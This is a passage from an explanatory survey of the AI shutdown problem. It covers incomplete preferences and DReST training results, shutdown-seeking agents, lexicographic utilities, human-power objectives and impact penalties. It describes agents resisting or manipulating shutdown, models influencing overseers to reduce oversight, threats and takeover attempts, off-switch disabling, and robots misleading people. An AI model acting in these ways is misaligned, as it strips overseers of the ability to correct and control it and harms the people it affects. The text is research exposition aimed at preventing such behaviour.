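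Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between a short run with two coins and a long run with four, it will prefer the long run to the short one once a fifth coin is added. An agent that satisfies POST prefers the long run with five coins to the long run with four, but it still has no preference between either of them and the short run. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning it can't rank all its options on one scale. Several theorems predict that agents will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, but all assume complete preferences.

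In the real world, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, but it can change how likely each length is. Thornley proved that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule for such cases: the agent works out how well each option would do at each possible length, adds up the results and ignores how likely each length is. In the table, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or spend one coin to make a long run more likely.

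| Option | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected coins | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 4 | 10% | 2.2 | **6** |
| Pay to prevent shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | **2.8** | 4 |

An ordinary agent maximizes expected coins, so it pays a coin to press the button that prevents shutdown. An agent that follows Thornley's rule doesn't press it, because paying would leave it with one coin fewer whether the run is short or long. It behaves as if it could not change when it will stop. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* expresses the hope that such an agent won't spend resources on resisting shutdown.

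The rule removes the agent's motive to prolong its own run, but not its motive to gather resources that help at every run length. If seizing a second machine would raise the agent's haul to three coins in a short run and six in a long one, the sum rises to nine, and the agent seizes the machine. The rule also gives weak protection when the agent can prevent shutdown without losing any coins, because the sum is then the same whether or not it does so.

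### Training an agent to be neutral

To train such agents, researchers use a reward function called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and can't remember its earlier choices. A button in the game delays shutdown, so the agent can choose between a short run and a long one. For collecting a coin of value c in round i, it receives

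reward = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/M

Here, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, M is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ (lambda) is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once. In round five, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, and a short run multiplies it by about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember which length it has overused, it does best by choosing at random each time and then collecting as much as it can.

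The researchers measure neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, in bits. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy under DReST gets the maximum score on both measures.

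They tested this in a single grid, whereas Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids of up to five by five squares and tested them on 200 grids based on new designs. Cullen and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward for coins. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar games and tested it on 1,000 more with larger coin values.

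| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

DReST made the agents much more neutral without making them less useful by this measure. The grid agents became more useful, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorizing the training grids. The grid agents' neutrality was about 0.75, the same as that of an agent that chooses one length about 78 per cent of the time. The language model chose the best long run in 436 of the 1,000 tests and the best short run in the other 564.

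These games had no overseer to resist, so Cullen and colleagues wrote 100 further prompts in which the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer and reducing oversight. The model with ordinary training did so 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent. That is a large drop, but an agent that undermines its overseer about half the time is not safe. The 47 per cent is also close to the rate we would expect if the model were choosing at random, as it had been trained to do.

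A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its test suits the theory better, because the models had to pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred, and a neutral agent shouldn't pay. According to this version, DReST lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts before DReST, and afterwards on 1 per cent of them for Qwen and none for Llama. Resistance would therefore almost disappear if a developer always took a model's most likely answer, but a model that sampled its answers at random, as language models often do, would still pay in about a quarter of cases.

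### The price of not caring

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that DReST agents look useful only because of how the researchers define usefulness. Suppose a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five, which gives it time to collect more coins. An agent that presses the button half the time gets the maximum usefulness score, because it collects every coin available at whichever length it chose. But it collects fewer coins on average than an agent that always presses the button, and the gap can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

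Thorstad compares this to an argument for tax evasion: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay your taxes, so you shouldn't pay them. This is a bad argument because not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores how its choices affect how long it can keep doing useful work. For example, a neutral delivery robot might toss a coin to decide whether to recharge its battery.

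With two lengths and a fair coin, the agent still gets at least half of the best possible total. With more lengths, it can lose a larger share. If there are 100 and nearly all the value is in one of them, a fully neutral agent loses about 99 per cent of it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness. They argue that agents following Thornley's rule in an uncertain world should behave like people who can't change how long they will live, and that such people still work hard. They haven't yet tested this. People could also recharge the robot themselves, or decide when a task deserves more time, although this would use some of the labour the robot was meant to save.

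Thorstad regards the lost performance as a safety tax and doubts that it is justified until someone shows that capable agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Whether it is justified depends on the task. Neutrality takes almost no performance away from an agent that answers questions in a few seconds. It takes the most from agents that run unsupervised for a long time, which also have the most time to benefit from power.

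### When training reaches past the episode

Designers who limit an agent to one episode assume that training stays within the same limit. Krueger and colleagues examined this assumption in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Their example is a content recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, as intended, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. An incentive is "hidden" if the system behaves as though it didn't exist. Krueger and colleagues warned that changing the learning algorithm or the training process could reveal such an incentive, even if the score stayed the same.

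Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one recommender earns 1 point in every episode. Another earns nothing in its first episode, while it manipulates its users, and 3 points in every episode after that. A learner that cares only about the current episode has no reason to give up the first episode's reward. But if the developer runs both systems for ten episodes and keeps the one with the higher total, it will keep the manipulative system, which has 27 points to the honest system's 10. This happens without either system planning beyond the current episode, because the developer selects on reward across all ten.

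A short horizon in the reward formula is not enough to remove the motive, because many ordinary decisions reward results over longer periods, such as keeping the version that retained the most customers over a year. Developers also need to check what their comparisons, updates and product decisions reward over those periods.

### Useful tasks are getting longer

Commercial pressure pushes towards longer episodes. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

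The exact horizons are less certain than the rate at which they double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizon is ten hours, the true one could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

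A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. A model may finish a ten-hour task much faster, but it will still take many steps. In the opening calculation, T is therefore rising, while n is probably falling as models get better at the skills that would help them gain access and resources. A horizon of 15 steps might be a safeguard with a machine that needs ten steps to gain power, but an agent limited to 15 steps can't rebuild a large program.

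A developer can try to keep both the long task and the short horizon by dividing the work. A ten-hour programming task could become ten one-hour episodes, each rewarded separately, with a judge deciding whether the work so far is promising. This is close to what MONA does, and its success depends on how accurate the judge is. Each episode also has to leave files and notes for the next. If the developer then scores the finished program and trains every episode on that score, the agent again has a reason to prepare in the first hour for what it will do in the last.

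## Can an agent's goal be its own shutdown, or power for people?

Designers use deadlines and neutrality about run length to stop an agent from minding its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Shutdown is of no use to people in itself, so the designers block it until the agent has finished a task for them.

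Ideally, the obstacle also tests for a dangerous ability. Designers who fear that an agent will learn to hack could lock its shutdown button in a safe with a coded lock and offer to open the safe in return for work. The agent then has to work for the button unless it learns to break the code, in which case it opens the safe and switches itself off. For an agent that should stay offline, the designers could put the shutdown instructions on a website.

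### What the goal would solve

Shutdown is easier to define than most goals. For example, it could mean that the agent's use of computing power falls below a threshold. In training, designers can give the agent a shutdown button and reward it for pressing the button. The same goal would suit an agent that makes paperclips and one that runs a business.

The goal of shutting down also avoids much of Bostrom's problem of endless checking, because a machine that has shut down can't check anything. An agent with this goal can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because any agent that is still thinking can be certain, by Descartes' argument, that it still exists. Any doubts it has about whether shutdown will work must come before the attempt.

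Goldstein and Robinson think the biggest advantage may be that the goal acts as a tripwire. If an agent escapes control, it switches itself off, and its designers learn that their controls were too weak. But the tripwire detects only the abilities that the obstacle tests for. For example, if the obstacle is a locked safe, an agent that learns to frighten its guards before it learns to break codes doesn't need to open the safe.

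### Faster ways to the off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied how to build systems that cooperate when their creators try to correct them. They rejected agents that value shutdown because such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. Threats are the worst form of this manipulation. Most agents that threaten people risk being switched off, but this agent wants to be switched off. It may also prefer causing real harm to bluffing if that makes people act faster.

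An agent's patience partly determines how tempted it is to threaten people into shutting it down. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 before discounting, and the assigned task takes 20 steps and always ends in shutdown. If the agent makes a threat instead, half the time people shut it down after three steps, and otherwise they lock the shutdown button away for good.

| Discount factor | Value of doing the task | Value of a threat | Value of a threat if shutdown takes 30 steps |
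|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | **0.36** | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | **0.82** | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 1 (no discounting) | **1.00** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column illustrates "slow shutdown", a remedy from Goldstein and Robinson. When the agent misbehaves, people cut its computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone, but they don't yet shut it down completely, which is its goal. Even the impatient agent then does better by working. The remedy is weaker on hard tasks. If the agent has only a 40 per cent chance of finishing, a threat that works half the time is the better plan even without discounting. Slow shutdown also does nothing about harm the agent has already set in motion.

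Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can learn from failures, because each one ends with the agent off. If an agent meant to draw cute animals draws disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its designers can change the incentives and start again. This reply is fair for disturbing pictures, but it assumes that the agent's first successful threat does little damage. Another suggestion is to use shutdown-seeking agents only during development and give the final product a different goal. This would spare customers such threats, but the product would have no tripwire.

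People can restart the agent, so it matters what counts as shutdown. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown may set up defences first, so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. An agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible needs someone, or something, to keep restarting it. Goldstein and Robinson expect a goal of permanent shutdown to give an agent less motive to entrench itself. But they acknowledge that an agent that regards all its copies and similar versions as itself might try to destroy the world so that none of them ever runs again.

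Even an agent with a shutdown button in reach might take control before pressing it, if it fears that the button will fail and that people will then stop it from trying again. Goldstein and Robinson answer that trying to disempower people is riskier, since people may block the attempt. If the button works 95 per cent of the time and a failed takeover means no shutdown, the agent should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent. As with the risk-averse agent that works for a few hundred dollars, the risk of failure deters weak systems but not one that is almost sure to succeed.

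They add that people who notice the attempt could let the agent shut down. That would end the danger quickly, but it would also remove the deterrent. If people always respond to a takeover attempt by switching the agent off, the agent will be shut down whether the attempt succeeds or fails, which makes the attempt a more reliable way to get shut down than the faulty button.

A shutdown goal is therefore not power-averse. Once the agent has a reliable off switch and doesn't expect to be restarted, more power neither helps nor hurts it. Until then, it gains from any power that makes shutdown sooner or more certain. It therefore seeks power over its own off switch, which people deliberately keep out of its reach to make it useful. As Goldstein and Robinson concede, the agent may also resist attempts to give it a different goal, because the new goal would make it less likely to shut down.

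### The sign of the rewards

An agent trained to press its shutdown button may come to care about pressing the button instead of shutting down, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing. To avoid this, Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal of shutdown into the rewards. They use a result from *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), a paper about AIXI, which is a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that no real computer could run. Death means that the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI treats death exactly like a state that it can never leave and where the reward is always 0.

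Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 0.5 per step while it runs, and someone then subtracts 1 from every reward.

| Reward per step | Value of running forever | Value of death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | Stay on |
| −0.5 | −5 | 0 | Die |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually leaves an agent's choices unchanged, because every option loses equally. But death keeps its value of 0, so a large enough subtraction makes every other option worse than dying. An agent that knows how its world works and never receives negative rewards will avoid an action that is certain to kill it if another action can lead to a positive reward. If all its rewards are negative, it will take a fatal action as soon as one is available.

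Martin and colleagues tentatively propose giving an agent negative rewards as a tripwire. The agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further, and its designers wouldn't have to specify which abilities are too dangerous. The researchers also warn that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to die is a hard design problem.

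A further difficulty is that an agent that must learn how its world works can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death or no risk at all. After surviving 20 steps, it puts the probability that the risk exists at only about 11 per cent, even if the risk is real. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on its actual path falls to zero in the long run. An agent that wants to die could therefore conclude that ordinary events will never kill it and turn to more drastic means.

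### Between wanting shutdown and fearing it

If a small change in the rewards can switch an agent from avoiding shutdown to seeking it, a designer might look for a point in between. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley's theorems are among those that predict that agents will interfere with the button, often even when they must give something up to do so. Patience made the agent in the earlier table more willing to work, but it can also make interference worse, because according to *The Shutdown Problem*, a more patient agent will give up more to manipulate the button.

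Soares and colleagues tried to balance the two motives exactly. Their agent has one utility function for its normal work and another for shutdown, weighted so that it is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. As in the earlier example with coins, this indifference is fragile. If the agent's prospects at work improve and the compensation for shutdown doesn't, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Even when exactly indifferent, it has no reason to keep the button working. Goldstein and Robinson think such precise weights would be considerably harder to train than a plain wish for shutdown.

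Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain the difficulty with a simple sum. If the value of shutting down doesn't depend on the task, and the value of the task doesn't depend on shutdown, then

total score = score for shutting down or staying on + score for the task

If the first score is fixed, the robot has the same bias whatever people tell it, so the score must change with the instruction. For example, it could include a bonus for shutting down or staying on as told. The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. Suppose a task is worth up to 10 points and the bonus is 11. The robot obeys if it has one task to do, but with three tasks it can earn 30 points by ignoring a shutdown order and only 11 by obeying, so it disobeys.

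Any finite bonus for obedience fails when there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus makes the robot obey, but the robot can't tell good work from bad because every obedient plan scores infinity. Benavoli and colleagues avoid both problems with a lexicographic utility, which compares plans by obedience first and uses the task score only to break ties. An obedient plan that does no work then beats a disobedient plan with a task score of 30, and among obedient plans, a task score of 7 beats a 3.

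Benavoli and colleagues doubt that a robot would learn this ordering reliably from examples of what people choose. If the records leave out whether people wanted a shutdown at the time, and staying on was the better choice in 70 cases out of 100, the robot learns to prefer staying on in general. Designers would have to build the ordering in, and the paper leaves open how to do that.

Absolute priorities also work badly under uncertainty. A robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to drive, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for it, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. But a robot might still miss the instruction, for example because its microphone is broken. If obedience comes before everything else, the robot would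 sacrifice its whole task for any reduction in that risk, which leads back to the endless checking Bostrom describes.

The model also assumes that the robot can't influence which order people give. A robot that gets the highest score for obeying either order can usually do more of its task if people tell it to carry on. If it can influence their choice, the tie-break gives it a reason to do so. The lexicographic rule therefore stops the robot from defying an order it has received, but not from gathering resources or persuading people not to tell it to stop.

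Benavoli and colleagues also argue that robots should allow for people having incomplete preferences. Someone who cares about both speed and safety may be unable to rank two plans, and if forced to choose, may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot will treat this as error. They prove that a robot with only a single best guess about what such a person wants will never let that person decide. In 1,000 simulated problems, with 30 noisy choices to learn from in each, a robot like this never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. They propose letting people answer that they can't compare two options, and having the robot keep a separate score for each thing a person values. The robot will then often be unable to rank its own options.

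### Measuring power for people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to avoid guessing what people want. Their robot is rewarded for how many different things people *could* achieve, and it forms no beliefs about which of these they are actually after. A goal is any event a person might want, such as reaching a particular place. The robot estimates V, the probability that the person would achieve the goal if they had it, and combines the estimates:

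X = sum of V^ζ over all of a person's possible goals

reward = −(sum of 1/X^ξ over all people)^η

X is roughly the number of goals a person can reliably achieve, and its base-2 logarithm is the person's power in bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1 so that reliable options count for more. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives an X of 2, or one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, gives an X of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits.

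The exponent ξ (xi), which Heitzig and Potham set to 1, makes the reward favour equality. If two people each have an X of 8, the sum of 1/X is 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. If one has 32 and the other has 2, their total is still six bits, but the sum rises to 0.53, which lowers the reward. The exponent η (eta), which is slightly above 1, discourages the robot from trading people's power now against their power later.

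When estimating V, the robot allows for human limits by assuming that people act partly from habit, make mistakes, and expect the worst of anything the robot hasn't promised not to do. It then chooses "softly", which means that better actions are more likely but none is certain. If one action has a long-run value of −1 and another −2, a typical setting makes the first 32 times as likely. This is meant to limit the damage if the measure leaves out something important about power.

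In worked examples, a robot built on these assumptions is fairly considerate. It labels its buttons and does what the labels say, because a person can't use a button to achieve anything without knowing what it does. It offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. A robot that maximized the older empowerment measure would offer as many as possible. If a patient person picks the wrong option 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before it acts. It usually divides resources equally, but if power grows with the square of a person's resources, it may give everything to one person.

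Heitzig and Potham also trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door kept a simulated person from part of the map. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. This shows that the measure can produce help without a stated task. The test had only one person and one door, so it provides little evidence about a world where people's aims conflict.

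### Power held on people's behalf

The robot's own power doesn't appear in the formula. The robot therefore loses nothing by gaining power if people's options stay the same, and it benefits if it can use that power to give people more options. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot gives them those switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches they can't use would only delay the next box. If each box held ten switches and people could read the labels on four, then after five boxes people would control 20 switches and the robot 30. The robot would also use its own switches if that were the only way to open the next box.

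The same pattern appears in an example where the robot decides whether its pause button and its destroy button work. A person has an X of 100 with the robot's help. The robot usually enables only the pause button, because a destroyed robot can never help again. If it expects the person to use the destroy button with a probability of one in 1,000 at each step, it enables that button only when the person would still have an X of at least 92 without the robot. The more heavily people depend on the robot, the less willing it is to let them destroy it. If they can do almost nothing without it, it disables the pause button too.

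The robot may also mislead people for their own good. In one example, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both know what the other will do, one is certain to achieve their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. With ζ at 2, the sum in the formula falls from 10 to about 3.6, so the robot prefers to let them hold these false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for false beliefs about what other people will do.

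In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare would rule out destroying people but not weakening their ability to overrule the agent. The people who hold that veto are a small part of the population, so their loss counts for little in the total. Counting power instead of welfare helps, because the ability to overrule the agent is a form of power. With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit of power can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. But the formula adds up everyone's gains. Reducing an overseer's X from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the sum, and raising another person's from 1,000 to 2,000 subtracts 0.0005, so gains to just over a thousand such people outweigh the overseer's loss.

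This objective therefore also redirects power-seeking, from the agent's own ends to its estimate of what people could do. It discourages the robot from gaining power by reducing people's power, unless the gains to others outweigh the loss. It comes closest to power aversion when the robot accounts for its own mistakes. If some of the switches could destroy the world, a robot that chooses softly will press one of them sooner or later. As the share of such switches grows from box to box, the expected harm of opening another eventually exceeds the benefit, and the robot does best to stop. Heitzig and Potham suggest strengthening this effect by making the robot assume a small chance that it will start to act at random, or even to minimize people's power. This would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

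## Can an agent be penalised for gaining power?

Heitzig and Potham's formula leaves out the robot's own power, so the robot may collect any number of switches as long as this doesn't reduce people's options. An impact penalty discourages such gains directly by subtracting from the agent's task reward. In the example with 100 paperclips, the designer could subtract a fixed amount for each extra unit of resources. Most research on impact penalties is about what to measure when power can take any form.

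### Why the task needs a ceiling

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea its general form:

U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ (mu) sets how heavily impact counts. Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have a maximum that the agent can approach fairly easily.

Suppose a quiet plan has a 99 per cent chance of making 100 paperclips and an impact of 1, while taking over the world's factories would make a trillion paperclips and have an impact of 1,000. If u is the number of paperclips, the takeover scores higher than the quiet plan unless μ is above about a billion. But at that setting the quiet plan scores far below zero and the agent does nothing, so no value of μ makes it choose the quiet plan.

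If u is instead 1 for at least 100 paperclips and 0 for fewer, the takeover adds only 0.01 to the quiet plan's 0.99, so the agent prefers the takeover only if μ is below about 0.00001. It prefers the quiet plan to doing nothing whenever μ is below 0.99, so any μ between these two values gives the behaviour the designer wants. When the task is capped, a small penalty can outweigh the tiny reason to expand that Bostrom's paperclip machine still had.

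### Measuring change in the world

The hard part is R. Every action moves atoms, and the differences spread, so no action leaves the physical world as it would have been. Counting physical change also gives absurd results. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes an AI whose work shifts the Earth's balance very slightly and so alters the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

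Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is one "cell". The AI estimates how likely each cell is if it runs and how likely the cell would have been if nobody had ever turned it on. R is the largest difference between the two estimates for any cell. Nobody has to measure the quantities, because the AI needs only its own estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI can't seize control of the world without changing some of these quantities in a predictable way.

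But the largest single difference can be tiny even when the overall change is enormous. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells without the AI, and any of a different million with it. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is almost zero even though the two futures have nothing in common. Adding up the differences over all cells would give 2, the highest total possible. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their measure could also work, and this case is a good reason to use one.

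They also propose measuring how hard the AI's influence would be to detect. If no record remains of someone who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had little impact. An ideal observer could learn facts about the world 50 years from now, one at a time, until they could tell with odds of about ten to one whether the AI had run. The fewer facts the observer needed, the greater the impact. This definition of impact is appealing, but no one can compute it.

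### Counting lost options

Later researchers measured what the agent can still do, which is much easier to calculate in a small model. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts with two examples. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break some eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, whereas a penalty would let the robot break the eggs if the reward for making the omelette were large enough.

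The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, and each step needed to get there multiplies it by a discount factor. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Relative reachability compares the agent's actual situation with a baseline:

penalty = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase was as bad as breaking a hundred. Suppose a world has 100 states and we ignore the time it takes to reach them. If pushing a box against a wall puts 10 states out of reach and pushing it into a corner puts 60, the newer measure gives penalties of 0.1 and 0.6, while the older one gives 1 for both.

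The "max" in the formula discards every increase in reachability, so relative reachability penalises an agent for doing damage but not for gaining power. An agent that steals a master key can still reach every room it could reach before, as well as many others, so it receives no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on changes in empowerment, the number of bits of influence the agent has, could miss cases where the agent loses one option and gains another. For example, its empowerment might not change if it replaced a dish on a conveyor belt with a vase, which would then fall off and break.

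### Preserving attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, charge the agent for gains as well as losses. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions that the agent doesn't pursue. For each one, Q_i(s,a) is the most auxiliary reward the agent could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best. A "no-op" is an action that does nothing. The agent then maximizes

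R(s,a) − λ × (sum of |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op)|) / (sum of Q_i(s,no-op))

Suppose an action earns a task reward of 1 and there is only one auxiliary reward. If the agent does nothing, the attainable value of that reward is 0.5, and the action would raise it to 0.8. Dividing the change of 0.3 by 0.5 and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of 0.6λ. With λ at 1, the action scores 0.4, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing, so the agent takes it. With λ at 2, the action scores −0.2, so the agent does nothing. An action that lowered the value from 0.5 to 0.2 would receive the same penalty.

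Dividing by the no-op value makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. It also reduces the penalty for gaining power when the agent already has a lot. If the attainable value had started at 5 instead of 0.5, the penalty for the same gain of 0.3 would have been only 0.06λ.

The penalty is closely related to POWER, which averages the best achievable value over many reward functions. If every auxiliary value rises, the penalty is proportional to the rise in their average. If some rise and others fall, POWER might stay the same, but the agent is still penalised for every change.

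Turner and colleagues argue that random auxiliary rewards can protect what people care about because different goals tend to depend on the same things. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers intended. If the robot leaves the machine intact, the designers can correct its reward and it can still do the right job. In later work, Turner described this as a game in which the AI learns its true objective only after it has started to act, so it should stay able to do well on a range of plausible objectives.

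Attainable utility preservation is power-averse because it penalises gains, as well as losses, in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. Suppose an agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding from them would increase its ability to earn almost any auxiliary reward, so a penalty for losses alone would not apply to hiding, but attainable utility preservation does penalise it. The agent would also be penalised for switching itself off when nobody else was going to, so it has a reason to stay roughly as powerful as it would have been without acting.

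### Compared with what?

The phrase "without acting" can mean several things, and the choice of baseline affects what the agent does.

| Baseline | The agent compares its situation with | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent started | Blocking changes that other people make |
| Inaction throughout | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own good results |
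| Inaction at each step | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Ignoring delayed effects |

Krakovna and colleagues use a sushi restaurant to illustrate the problem with using the starting state as a baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore it. An agent penalised for this loss takes the dish off the belt, although its task has nothing to do with sushi.

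If the agent compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it leaves the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. Suppose instead that the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives a penalty at every later step while the vase is intact. It can stop these penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, breaking the vase can avoid a loss of up to 15 points.

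An agent should sometimes undo its own effects. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens the door to fetch groceries and should then close it. They think the incentive to undo effects is most dangerous over long periods, when people may have made plans that depend on what the agent did.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step penalises the agent only once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this method can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it is about to break, it is already on the belt and would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

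The off-switch example of Turner and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is on, and γ is 0.996. The agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it does so at the first step, the change is only 1 under a one-step comparison, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable the switch at the second. Compared with actually being off, the change is 250.

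The remedy is to simulate both cases further into the future, with the agent idle in each, and compare what follows. This requires a good model of the world and a decision about how far ahead to look. It also assumes that idleness is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash. The agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

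### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. The agent could earn a reward of 1, usually for reaching a goal, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused a particular side effect. The side effects, one in each gridworld, were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The penalty used 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67.

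| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction throughout | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction throughout | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, inaction at each step, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
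| Attainable utility, inaction at each step, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the last agent, which had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, passed every test. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it made only the one-step comparison. Turner and colleagues designed or chose these worlds to expose specific failures, so the results show that these failures occur and that the remedies can work. They don't show how common the failures would be elsewhere, or how often the remedies would work. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that relative reachability would probably also have passed if it had used the same baseline and penalised gains.

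The penalty can also keep the agent from finishing its task. In the off-switch test, the agent can't both leave the switch alone and reach its goal, so the best result is for people to switch it off with its task unfinished. In the other tests with a goal square, the model-free agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1, because it was also penalised for losing power. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The change then equals the whole denominator, so the agent scores 1 − λ for finishing.

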